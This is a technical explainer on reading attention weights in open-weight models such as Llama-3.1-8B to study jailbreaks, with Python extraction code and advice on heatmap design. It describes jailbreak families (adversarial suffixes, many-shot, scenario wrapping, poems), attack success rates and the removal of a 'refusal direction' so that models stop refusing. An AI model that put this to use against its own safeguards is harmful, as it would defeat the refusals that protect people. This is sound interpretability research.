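# Attention weights and heatmaps as evidence about jailbreaks in open language models

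## Attention, refusal and jailbreaks

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Attention is the part of that computation that carries information from one position in the text to another. Each pair of positions has an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of information the later position takes from the earlier one. Some companies publish their models' parameters, as Meta does for Llama, and anyone who runs such an open-weight model can read its attention weights. Researchers often draw them as heatmaps, grids in which a stronger colour means a larger weight.

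Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Several research groups have used attention weights to explain how jailbreaks work, and their explanations differ. Readers need some knowledge of where the weights come from, which positions in a prompt matter, and what counts as a successful attack to judge between them.

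### One attention head

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the transformer, the architecture that Llama models use. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position and updates these vectors many times. Attention heads do some of this updating.

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys together settle how much each position takes from each other position. The value holds the content that a position passes on. For position i and an earlier position j, the head computes an attention score from the dot product of the query at i and the key at j:

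sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so long vectors give large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step into a region where the gradients a network learns from almost vanish.

A model that writes text from left to right must not use tokens that come later. The head therefore applies a causal mask, which sets the score for every later position to minus infinity. Then the softmax function turns each row of scores into attention weights:

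αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so masked positions get no weight, and the remaining weights in the row sum to 1. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V. Some papers use "attention score" for both the weight and the number before the softmax, which often causes confusion.

Take the three tokens "Name", "a" and "river", and a head whose keys have four entries, so that √dₖ = 2. Let the keys be (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0), and let the query at "river" be (2, 0, 2, 0). The dot products are 2, 0 and 4, and the scores are 1, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the query at "a" is (2, 0, 0, 2), all three scores in its row equal 1. The mask removes the third, and the other two positions get half each.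 "Name" comes first and can only take from itself. The attention map of this head is then:

| Position | "Name" | "a" | "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Name" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "a" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "river" | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The attention map shows the weights but not the values they multiply. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through one more learned matrix to get its output. Suppose that, after this last matrix but before weighting, the content from the three positions is (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1). The head output at "river" is then about (3.1, 1.6). Most of it comes from "Name", which contributes (2.4, 0) with a weight of 0.24. "River" itself contributes only (0.67, 0.67), but it would be the brightest cell in its row of a heatmap because it has the largest weight.

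### Layers and the running state

The running example below is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about 8 billion parameters. According to Meta's paper on the model family, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B version has 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer, and a vector of 4,096 entries at each position. The model specifications in *AISA* (2026) list queries and keys of 128 entries for each head. One prompt produces 32 × 32 = 1,024 attention maps. For a prompt of 100 tokens, these maps hold more than five million weights that the mask does not force to zero, so almost every study works with some summary of them.

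The 8B model has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Meta adopted this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, to make the model faster and save memory. Each head still has its own queries and therefore its own attention map, but altering a shared key or value affects all four heads that use it.

The layers run one after another, and each adds to what is already there. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector xᵢ at position i starts as a fixed encoding of the token, and every layer then makes two additions:

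x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The first addition is the sum of all the head outputs in the layer. The second comes from a small network, the MLP, that works on each position separately. These additions accumulate in a vector, the running state, which papers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the running state at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

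Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, so anything the model uses from a harmful request when it begins its answer must have passed through attention heads. The route can be indirect, because by the middle layers the running state at any one position already contains information from earlier positions. A large attention weight on a word in layer 20 therefore applies to everything that has accumulated at that word's position, which may have little to do with the word itself.

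### The chat format

A chat model receives a single string of tokens in which special markers separate the parts. Meta's documentation page for *Llama 3.1* gives an example. The string opens with a start-of-text marker. A header containing the word "system" then introduces the system text, which consists of two dates and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and an end-of-turn marker closes that part. The user part has the same structure, with a header containing the word "user", the text "What is the capital of France?" and an end-of-turn marker. The string ends with a header containing the word "assistant", and the model's answer begins after it.

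The final template tokens are those between the end of the user text and the start of the answer, and they are the same in every prompt. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) locates the end-of-turn marker fifth from the end of the input in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Meta documents the same format for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. So there are five final template tokens: the end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens the header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break.

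These five positions are useful to researchers because they carry no content of their own, so any difference in the running state there between two prompts must come from earlier text. They are also the last positions the model processes before it produces the first word of its answer, and that word often settles whether the answer is a refusal. Most measurements in the jailbreak literature track how much these five positions, or only the last one, take from other parts of the prompt.

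### Refusal and jailbreaks

A model trained only on large amounts of text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one in a further stage of training. For Llama 2-Chat, the documentation page *Llama 2*, by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, lists supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training favours the answers that people prefer. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* that both methods show the model prompts and responses, along with some signal of which behaviour is wanted. Because the model learns to refuse from examples, its refusals may not extend to requests that look unlike them.

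The training leaves a detectable trace. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of harmful and harmless instructions and averaged the running states at the final template tokens over each set. The difference between the two averages is a vector, and for each model they selected one such vector as the "refusal direction". When they erased it from the running state, the models largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that the information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues caution that the name refers only to the direction's effect. The direction might represent refusal, "harm" or "danger".

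Jailbreaks change only the prompt, not the model's parameters. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) describe a jailbreak prompt as a harmful request with other text before it, after it, or both. Many-shot jailbreaking puts a long series of example exchanges before the request. AutoDAN and PAIR, two automatic methods that write readable prompts, wrap the request in a scenario. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends an adversarial suffix, a string of mostly meaningless tokens that an automatic search has found to make the model more likely to comply.

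This scheme fits attention research well because the harmful request stays intact, so a researcher can add up the attention weight on it. It does not cover every jailbreak. Sorokoletova and colleagues study requests rewritten as poems, which express the harmful content in figurative language throughout the text. A researcher has to label which words carry that content before measuring attention to it.

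### How researchers count a success

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully. It depends heavily on who or what grades the replies. The simplest method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues use it, but they note that it misses incoherent replies and replies with nothing harmful in them. They therefore also use a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, use the classifier from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which scores each reply from 0 to 1. They count 0.65 and above as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and anything between as borderline. The failures include replies that begin by agreeing and then decline. Sorokoletova and colleagues combine the verdicts of three language models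 and have people check the results. By this measure, 563 of their 1,200 poems (46.9%) succeeded, compared with 10.4% of the same requests in prose.

The system prompt can matter as much as the grader. Arditi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with its refusal direction removed on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attack succeeded on 22.6% of requests with Meta's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Alibaba's Qwen-7B, the rates were 79.2% with the default system prompt and 74.8% without. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking attacks or models. Comparisons within one paper are more informative when the grader and system prompt stay the same.

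### Four claims about attention

The simplest attention-based explanation of jailbreaks is that attention shifts away from the harmful request. To measure this, Hu and colleagues add up the weight that each head gives to the request's tokens from the last prompt position, once with the jailbreak text around the request and once without, and divide the first sum by the second. If this explanation is right, the ratio should drop below 1 as an attack develops, and drop further as the success rate rises. An equal drop with harmless text of the same length would count against the explanation.

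According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, an adversarial suffix supplies most of what attention writes into the final template tokens, far more than ordinary text in the same place would. They measure this using attention head outputs rather than attention weights alone, so the measure includes the content each position passes on. If they are right, an attack should fail once the final template tokens can no longer receive information from the suffix.

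A third group locates the effect in particular heads. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measure how much each head adds along the refusal direction. They claim that some heads contribute strongly when the model refuses a plain harmful request and much less when an attack succeeds, while other heads keep contributing. This claim needs to be tested against randomly chosen heads. Suppressing the identified heads should make the model comply, while suppressing the same number of random heads should not.

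Sorokoletova and colleagues are more doubtful about attention. They propose that attention weights reflect a prompt's style, while the computation that determines whether the model refuses happens largely elsewhere, for instance in the MLPs. If they are right, a simple classifier given only a summary of the attention weights should be able to tell poems from prose, but should be much worse at telling refusals from harmful answers.

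The claims overlap. Because each row of weights sums to 1, any weight that a suffix gains in a head must come from other positions, which include the harmful request, so the effects Hu and Ben-Tov report may be the same shift in attention. A head might also stop contributing because its attention has moved. But it can also stop contributing with its weights unchanged, if the content at the positions it attends to has changed, and a heatmap would not show that change. The fourth claim only partly conflicts with the others, because attention could carry the decisive information in a few heads and still look uninformative in a summary that merges all heads in a layer, as Sorokoletova and colleagues' does.

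### Observation and intervention

An observation records a model's internal values as it processes a prompt and compares them across prompts. An intervention changes one of those values during the computation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Yin and colleagues call their finding that certain heads become less active under attack a statistical association, and they use interventions to test for causation.

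One of three recurring interventions is ablation, in which a researcher removes a component's output, for instance by setting it to zero, to see what depends on it. Yin and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean pushing an attention head's output against the refusal direction.

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier positions. It sets the relevant scores to minus infinity, as a causal mask does. In the three-token example, stopping "river" from attending to "Name" would leave weights of 0.12 on "a" and 0.88 on "river", since the row must still sum to 1.

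In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal value from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If copying values from a successful attack into a failed one makes the failed one succeed, those values affect whether the attack works.

### The models behind the evidence

The main attention analyses rest on a small set of models:

| Study | Open models | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
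| Hu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B v0.2 | Attention leaves the harmful request |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, with checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B | The suffix dominates the final template tokens |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | Attacks suppress particular heads |
| Sorokoletova and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Attention registers style more than refusal |

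All of these models are small, and most are old as of October 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from July 2024. The largest model in the table has 14 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Yin and colleagues added a preliminary analysis of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but they treat it only as a supplement because too few attacks on the model succeeded.

None of the four studies includes Llama 4 or Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, and their results may differ on these models. The Llama 4 entry in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists different chat markers for headers and the end of a turn, so a researcher repeating the measurements at the final template tokens would first have to locate those tokens again.

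## Reading attention weights from a Llama model

Most researchers who measure attention in open models run them with Transformers, a Python library that Hugging Face maintains. By default, it uses a fast method that computes the output of each attention head without forming a table of attention weights. A researcher who wants the weights has to select a slower method and request them. The researcher also has to check the result, because until a fix in May 2024 the library returned some tables for Llama models that wrongly showed tokens attending to text that came after them.

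### One extraction from start to finish

The following Python code reads every attention weight that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct computes for the question in Meta's example prompt:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="auto",
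    attn_implementation="eager",
)

messages = [{"role": "user", "content": "What is the capital of France?"}]
inputs = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    messages, add_generation_prompt=True,
    return_dict=True, return_tensors="pt",
).to(model.device)

with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)

maps = torch.stack([a[0].float().cpu() for a in out.attentions])
```

The model's 8 billion parameters take up about 16 GB in bfloat16, which uses two bytes per value. The setting `attn_implementation="eager"` selects the slower method of computing attention.

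`apply_chat_template` wraps the question in the chat format and tokenizes the result. The question has seven tokens, but the whole prompt has about forty because the template adds a system part and markers. The option `add_generation_prompt=True` adds the header that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the prompt would lack four of the five final template tokens, and any measurement "at the last position" would refer to the wrong token.

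The code applies the template once and passes the tokens directly to the model. Some scripts format the prompt as text and then tokenize it separately, which can easily produce two start-of-text markers because the template includes one and the tokenizer adds another. The first position in a prompt is usually an attention sink, meaning it receives much of the attention weight regardless of the text. A second start marker therefore distorts the map where the weights are largest and shifts every later token by one position.

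The last few lines run the prompt through all 32 layers once (a forward pass) and collect the weights. The field `out.attentions` contains one array per layer, each with dimensions 1 × 32 × n × n, for one prompt, 32 heads and n tokens. After stacking, `maps[layer, head, i, j]` is the weight αᵢⱼ that position i gives to position j. Python counts from 0, so one paper's layer 20 may be layer 19 or 21 in another.

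These numbers are attention weights, the values after the softmax. The Transformers library has no similar option for returning the attention scores before the softmax. An answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to access raw attention logits?* recommends changing the library's code or attaching hooks, small functions that run when a chosen part of the model finishes running.

### Why the fast methods return no weights

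Hugging Face's *Attention backends* describes the main interchangeable implementations of attention in Transformers, which the library calls backends. The basic backend, "eager", follows the attention formula literally and computes the full n × n table for every head. Storing the table in memory becomes a bottleneck for long prompts. The default backend, "sdpa", calls PyTorch's built-in function for scaled dot product attention, which automatically picks the fastest method available on Nvidia hardware. The FlashAttention-2 backend splits the computation into blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory.

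The three-token example shows why computing attention in blocks leaves no weights to read. The scores at "river" were 1, 0 and 2, with exponentials 2.72, 1 and 7.39, and the contents of the three positions were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (1, 1). Suppose the first block contains "Name" and "a". The program multiplies each content by its exponential and keeps two running totals: (27.2, 10) for the contents and 3.72 for the exponentials. It can then discard the two scores. The second block contains "river" and brings the totals to (34.6, 17.4) and 11.11. Dividing the contents total by the exponentials total gives (3.1, 1.6), the same head output as before.

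The program never computed the weights 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. It could not have computed the first two while it held their scores, because it did not yet have the final total of 11.11. Real implementations work the same way, except that they also rescale the totals as they go to keep the exponentials from overflowing. They save time by not writing out the table, which they would have to do to return the weights.

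PyTorch's attention layer has the same trade-off. According to the PyTorch forum thread *Causal masking hint*, PyTorch recommends improving performance by turning off the layer's option to return weights. The layer can then use a fused implementation, which carries out several steps as one operation.

When asked for weights under sdpa, some older versions of Transformers switched to the eager method for that run, while others stopped with an error. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that in version 5 the library attaches a hook to each attention module and collects the second item the module returns. The sdpa backend returns no weights there, so `out.attentions` contains no usable maps, even though the model's answer is normal. The `torch.stack` line in the code above would then fail, which is better than continuing with missing data.

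Attention weights can be missing even with eager selected. Version 5 of Transformers introduced a bug in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that left the attention field empty even when a user had asked for weights (*Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*). Custom code can cause the same problem, because the library's hooks attach only to a particular class of attention module and never run if a researcher has replaced that class without registering the replacement.

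### The 2024 masking bug

The 2024 bug arose from the switch between backends. For ordinary prompts under sdpa, Transformers did not build a causal mask, because PyTorch's function can apply the causal rule itself. When a user requested attention weights, the Llama code switched to the eager method, which needs a mask to apply the causal rule, but still supplied none. As a result, every position could attend to later positions.

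One faulty map came from running Llama-2-7B-chat on the text "Cats chase dogs", which is six tokens long including the start token. In the first head of the first layer, the start token's weights were 0.35, 0.20, 0.04, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.26. The start token has nothing before it and can only attend to itself, so its weights should have been a 1 followed by five zeros. Instead, about 65% of the weight went to later tokens.

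All the rows in this map still sum to 1, because the softmax normalises any scores it receives. The last row also looks normal. No tokens come after the last position, so the missing mask doesn't change its weights in the first layer. From the second layer onwards the last row is wrong, because the earlier positions already contain information from later text, but the error isn't visible in the map. Most jailbreak measurements use rows from the end of the prompt, so a researcher who saved only those rows could easily miss the problem.

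Researchers who write their own attention functions can run into a similar fault. Transformers lets users register a new function, for instance to record weights, but the library creates no mask unless they also register a matching mask function. The commit message for *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*, a change to the library's documentation, describes how this happened in one of its author's own projects. The causal mask disappeared without warning, so the model could see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

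### Four checks

A few more lines of code would have exposed the 2024 bug, along with a duplicated start token:

```python
row_sums = maps.sum(dim=-1)
assert (row_sums - 1).abs().max() < 0.01
assert maps.triu(diagonal=1).max() == 0
assert (inputs["input_ids"] == tokenizer.bos_token_id).sum() == 1

model.set_attn_implementation("sdpa")
with torch.no_grad():
    fast = model(**inputs).logits
print((out.logits - fast).abs().mean() / fast.abs().mean())
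```

The first assertion tests whether each row sums to 1. It needs a tolerance because bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change each weight, and therefore the row's sum, by up to 0.4%. The code converts the weights to 32-bit numbers before adding them, since adding in bfloat16 would introduce more rounding error.

The next assertion checks that the weights above the diagonal, which are the weights on later tokens, are 0. It needs no tolerance because the softmax turns a masked score into exactly 0. The map of "Cats chase dogs" fails this assertion. The last assertion counts the start tokens.

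The final lines run the same prompt under the fast backend and compare the logits, the numbers the model converts into probabilities for the next token. All backends should perform the same computation, so a large difference means something has gone wrong. The 2024 bug would also have shown up here, because the model actually ran without a mask, which changed its output.

Some difference between backends is normal because they add numbers in different orders and round differently. In *Output logits differ significantly for differenet attn_implementations on image inputs*, zzigakovacic, a user of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, reported an average relative difference of about 1% for text and 25% for images. Rounding can't easily explain the difference for images. A researcher who is unsure of the cause can load the model in 32-bit precision and repeat the comparison. Rounding errors should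 almost disappear, while a missing mask would cause about as much difference as before.

After this comparison, the model has to go back to the eager backend before it can return more weights. Running one prompt at a time is also simplest, because processing several together means padding the shorter ones with filler tokens, whose rows have no meaning and may fail these tests.

### Square maps, single rows and shared keys

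A forward pass on a prompt gives a square map for each head, with a row and a column for every token. When the model also writes an answer, the library's `generate` function returns one entry for each generated token, and each entry contains one block of weights per layer, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*.

The first entry covers the whole prompt. After that, the model caches the keys and values of earlier positions and processes one token at a time, so each later entry adds a single row per head. For a 40-token prompt and a three-token answer, the maps have dimensions 40 × 40, 1 × 41 and 1 × 42.

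The model chooses the first word of its answer from the running state at the last prompt position, so the weights relevant to that choice are in the bottom row of the first entry's square map. The single row in the second entry belongs to the first answer token, which the model processes to choose the second. A study of what happens just before a refusal begins therefore needs only the prompt pass, without generating any text.

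A researcher can get one square map of the prompt and the answer together by running the finished text through a single forward pass. The causal mask prevents the answer from affecting the prompt's rows, so their weights are the same as in a pass over the prompt alone, apart from rounding.

Llama-3.1-8B uses grouped-query attention but still has 32 different attention maps per layer, because heads that share keys have different queries. In the three-token example, the query (2, 0, 2, 0) at "river" gave weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so that head attends mostly to "river" itself. A second head that shares the same keys might have the query (0, 2, 0, 2). Its dot products would be 2, 4 and 0, giving weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so it would attend mostly to "a".

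Sharing keys and values reduces the size of the cache. For each token, the cache holds 32 layers × 8 sets × 128 entries for the keys and the same number for the values, which takes about 131 kilobytes in 16-bit numbers. A 4,000-token prompt needs 0.5 GB of cache, and its attention maps are more than sixty times as large.

### Memory

A full set of maps contains 32 × 32 × n × n values, at two bytes each. The total grows with the square of the prompt's length:

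| Prompt length | All maps | Last row of every map |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 82 MB | 0.4 MB |
| 1,000 tokens | 2 GB | 2 MB |
| 4,000 tokens | 33 GB | 8 MB |

At 4,000 tokens, the maps take twice as much memory as the model. Many-shot jailbreaks quickly reach this length. Almost half of the stored values are zeros above the diagonal, so saving only the lower triangle would nearly halve the memory needed, though it would still grow with the square of the sequence length.

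Storage is also a problem in studies with many short prompts. Sorokoletova and colleagues, who compared harmful requests in prose and verse, stored about 600 GB of attention data for about 2,400 prompts. That is about 250 MB per prompt, roughly what Llama-3.1-8B would produce for a 350-token prompt.

### Keeping only what a study needs

The option `output_attentions=True` keeps the attention maps from all layers in memory until the forward pass ends. It suits short prompts and the checks above, which require complete maps.

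For long prompts, a researcher can attach a hook to each layer's attention module. The hook copies the rows of interest from the module's output and discards the rest. Keeping the rows of all five final template tokens takes 41 MB at 4,000 tokens, compared with 33 GB for the full maps. The eager method still builds each layer's full maps before the hook runs. They take about 1 GB per layer in 16-bit numbers, and briefly more while the softmax runs in 32-bit, but the program can free this memory before it runs the next layer.

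Saved rows are harder to check than complete maps. The fifth row from the bottom has only four later positions where misplaced weight could appear, and the bottom row has none. It therefore makes sense to run the four checks on a complete map from a short prompt, with the same model and library version, before switching to saved rows.

A third option is TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internal values of language models. Earlier versions rewrote each supported model in the library's own code, and any mismatch with the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, which wraps the original Hugging Face model instead. TransformerBridge supported 48 architectures, including Llama, at its release in April 2026.

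`run_with_cache` returns the model's output and a cache of internal values. The code in the TransformerLens migration guide gets the first layer's attention maps from this cache under the name `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`, after calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` to make the older names available. By default, this call also transforms some of the model's parameters into a form convenient for certain analyses. Adding `no_processing=True` keeps the original parameters.

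The bridge relies on the underlying Hugging Face code, so that code's attention backend matters. A researcher can set the backend by loading the model in Transformers with the eager setting and passing it to the bridge through the `hf_model` option. Passing in the token IDs from `apply_chat_template` is also safer than passing in the formatted text, because TransformerLens may add its own start token to text.

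The store can become very large because by default it contains many internal values besides the maps. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a filter, `names_filter`, that limits the store to chosen items, such as the maps of one layer. The filter can't select rows within a map, so one layer still takes 1 GB at 4,000 tokens. To save only single rows, a researcher would again write a hook.

| Method | What it keeps | Size at 4,000 tokens |
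|---|---|---|
| `output_attentions=True` | Every map in every layer | 33 GB |
| Hooks on the attention modules | Chosen rows, here five per map | 41 MB |
| TransformerLens with a filter | Every map in the chosen layers | 1 GB per layer |

TransformerLens is most useful when a study goes on to change the model's internal values. Its hooks can replace values as well as read them, so the same few lines of code can record a head's output or perform ablation and activation patching. At its release, the bridge did not yet support the library's earlier option for splitting a model across several GPUs. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, but a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers usually doesn't, because it needs about 140 GB.

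### Models without a full map in every layer

Every layer of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 uses full causal attention, so each position can attend to all earlier ones. Many other open models restrict attention in some layers to save time and memory, so a zero in their attention maps may only mean that the layer could not attend to that position.

Hu and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues both studied Gemma 2, which alternates between full-attention layers and sliding-window layers. In a sliding-window layer, a position can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. This makes no difference to a prompt of a few hundred tokens, but it could affect long many-shot prompts. In three out of every four layers, Llama 4 divides the text into chunks of 8,192 tokens, and a position cannot attend to earlier chunks.

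Windows matter much more in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, where every other layer has a window of only 128 tokens. If a harmful request ends more than 128 tokens before the answer begins, the final template tokens cannot attend to it directly in half of the layers. Adding harmless text after the request would therefore lower the measured attention to the request, even if the added text had no effect on refusal. A fair comparison would have to leave out the windowed layers or keep the distance between the request and the answer the same.

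The row-sum check also fails on gpt-oss. Each head adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than 1.

Some models have layers with no attention weights. Hugging Face's documentation for LFM2, a model family from Liquid AI, describes a setting that lists which layers use attention. The other layers use short convolutions, which combine each position with a few of its neighbours. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses linear attention in three out of four layers. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size and has no softmax to divide a total weight of 1 among the earlier positions.

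For an unfamiliar model, the layer types in its configuration show which attention maps to expect. Hugging Face recommends the AttentionMaskVisualizer tool in Transformers for seeing which tokens a model can attend to.

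## Drawing heatmaps and comparing them across prompts

Llama-3.1-8B produces 1,024 attention maps for a prompt, so drawing a single heatmap means leaving out or combining most of the numbers. Comparing two prompts is even harder because a jailbreak prompt is usually longer than the plain request, and even harmless extra text tends to lower the attention weight on everything else.

### Three kinds of heatmap

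A token-by-token heatmap shows the attention map of a single head, and researchers use it to work out what that head does. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. One head in layer 4 attends mostly to the previous token, which would appear in a heatmap as a line just below the diagonal. BertViz, a tool described in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), draws attention weights as lines between two copies of the text and can also show thumbnails of many heads at once.

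A layer-by-head heatmap has one cell per head, coloured by a number computed from that head's map. This helps locate where in a model something happens. Vig and Belinkov coloured the cells by the share of attention that goes to nouns, and found one head in layer 9 that puts 43% of its attention on nouns, against an average of 21% over all heads. The tool in *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (2023) has a similar grid, and clicking a cell opens that head's attention.

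The third kind of heatmap shows the prompt itself, with each word shaded by the attention it receives. It is the easiest to read but discards the most information, because each token gets only one number. Tools differ in which number they use. *AttViz* (2020) describes a tool that emphasises the diagonal of the map, which is the weight each token gives to itself. For a jailbreak study, the weight each token receives from the end of the prompt would normally be more useful.

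With the array `maps` from the extraction code, and `start` and `end` marking the tokens of the harmful request, one line gives the numbers for each kind:

```python
one_head = maps[layer, head]                        # token by token
by_head = maps[:, :, -1, start:end].sum(dim=-1)     # layer by head
shading = maps[layer, :, -1, :].mean(dim=0)         # one value per token
```

A correct heatmap can still suggest a wrong explanation. Vig and Belinkov measured how often each head connects grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. The previous-token head in layer 4 scored highest, at 42%, but it barely responds to content. Neighbouring words are often grammatically related, so a head that always attends to the previous token scores well.

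### Rows, heads and colours

Hu and colleagues read only the row of the last prompt position. Sorokoletova and colleagues read the rows of the first 50 generated tokens, split into early, middle and late phases, to show how attention develops as the model writes. Unlike the last prompt row, however, these rows will differ between a refusal and a harmful answer partly because the two contain different words.

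Averaging over all rows creates a different problem because it favors early tokens. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over a four-token text. The first token receives 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25 from the four rows, an average of 0.52. The last token receives 0.25 from the only row that can attend to it. In shaded text, the first token would look about twice as important as the last, even though the head spreads its weight evenly in every row.

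Researchers then have to combine the heads' weights. Suppose one of the 32 heads in a layer gives the request a weight of 0.50 and the others give it 0.01. The mean is about 0.025, the same as if every head had given it 0.025. The maximum distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.50 in the first and 0.025 in the second, but it ignores all heads except one. Sorokoletova and colleagues take the maximum over Qwen3-14B's 40 heads at each position. These maxima can sum to more than 1. If one head gives two positions 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the maxima are 0.9 and 0.9.

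The choice of colour scale matters most when weights are small. On a linear scale from 0 to 1 with 256 shades, weights of 0.01 and 0.06 are only about 13 shades apart. A logarithmic scale uses as many shades between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. This reveals faint patterns, but it also makes negligible weights look substantial. Masked cells need a separate colour because their weight is zero, which has no logarithm.

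Two heatmaps also need the same scale for their colours to be comparable. Vig and Belinkov state that they use a different scale for each part of speech. This works for finding the heads that favour nouns, but the same shade may stand for different shares of attention in the noun and verb heatmaps. Heatmaps of ratios have a related weakness, because a head whose weight on the request falls from 0.0004 to 0.0002 gets the same colour as one whose weight falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

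Cropping a heatmap can remove the tokens a study is about. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) averages the heads of one layer and plots only the first 30 × 30 tokens, for readability. In the forty-token example prompt from Meta's chat format, the same crop would leave out most of the question and all the final template tokens.

### Attention sinks

The left-hand column is the brightest part of most heatmaps because the first token is usually an attention sink, a term from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In that paper's 4,096-token texts, the last position often gave more than half its weight to the first token in every layer except the bottom two.

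Llama models have strong attention sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token is at least 0.8. Such heads make up 46% of the total in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, used a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. By that measure, 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B have a sink, both before and after chat training. The percentage depends heavily on the threshold and the text length. It tends to fall as texts get longer, so Gu and colleagues recommend keeping the length fixed.

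Sinks appear because each row of weights must sum to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and weight on the first token adds little to the head's output because that token's value vector is very small. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token and adds almost nothing to the running state. They argue that sinks stop information from different positions from blending as it passes through many layers. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the start token.

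A sink can hide a large difference between two prompts. The table shows invented weights from the last position in one head:

| | First token | Request | Added text | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Prompt B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Prompt A, rescaled without the first token | – | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prompt B, rescaled without the first token | – | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

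The first two rows would look nearly identical on a linear colour scale. Dividing each remaining weight by 1 − s, where s is the weight on the sink, makes the difference obvious.

Rescaling has a cost, which Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, make explicit. Since the first token's value is close to zero, a head's output is approximately

(1 − s) × (the sum of the other values, weighted by the rescaled weights)

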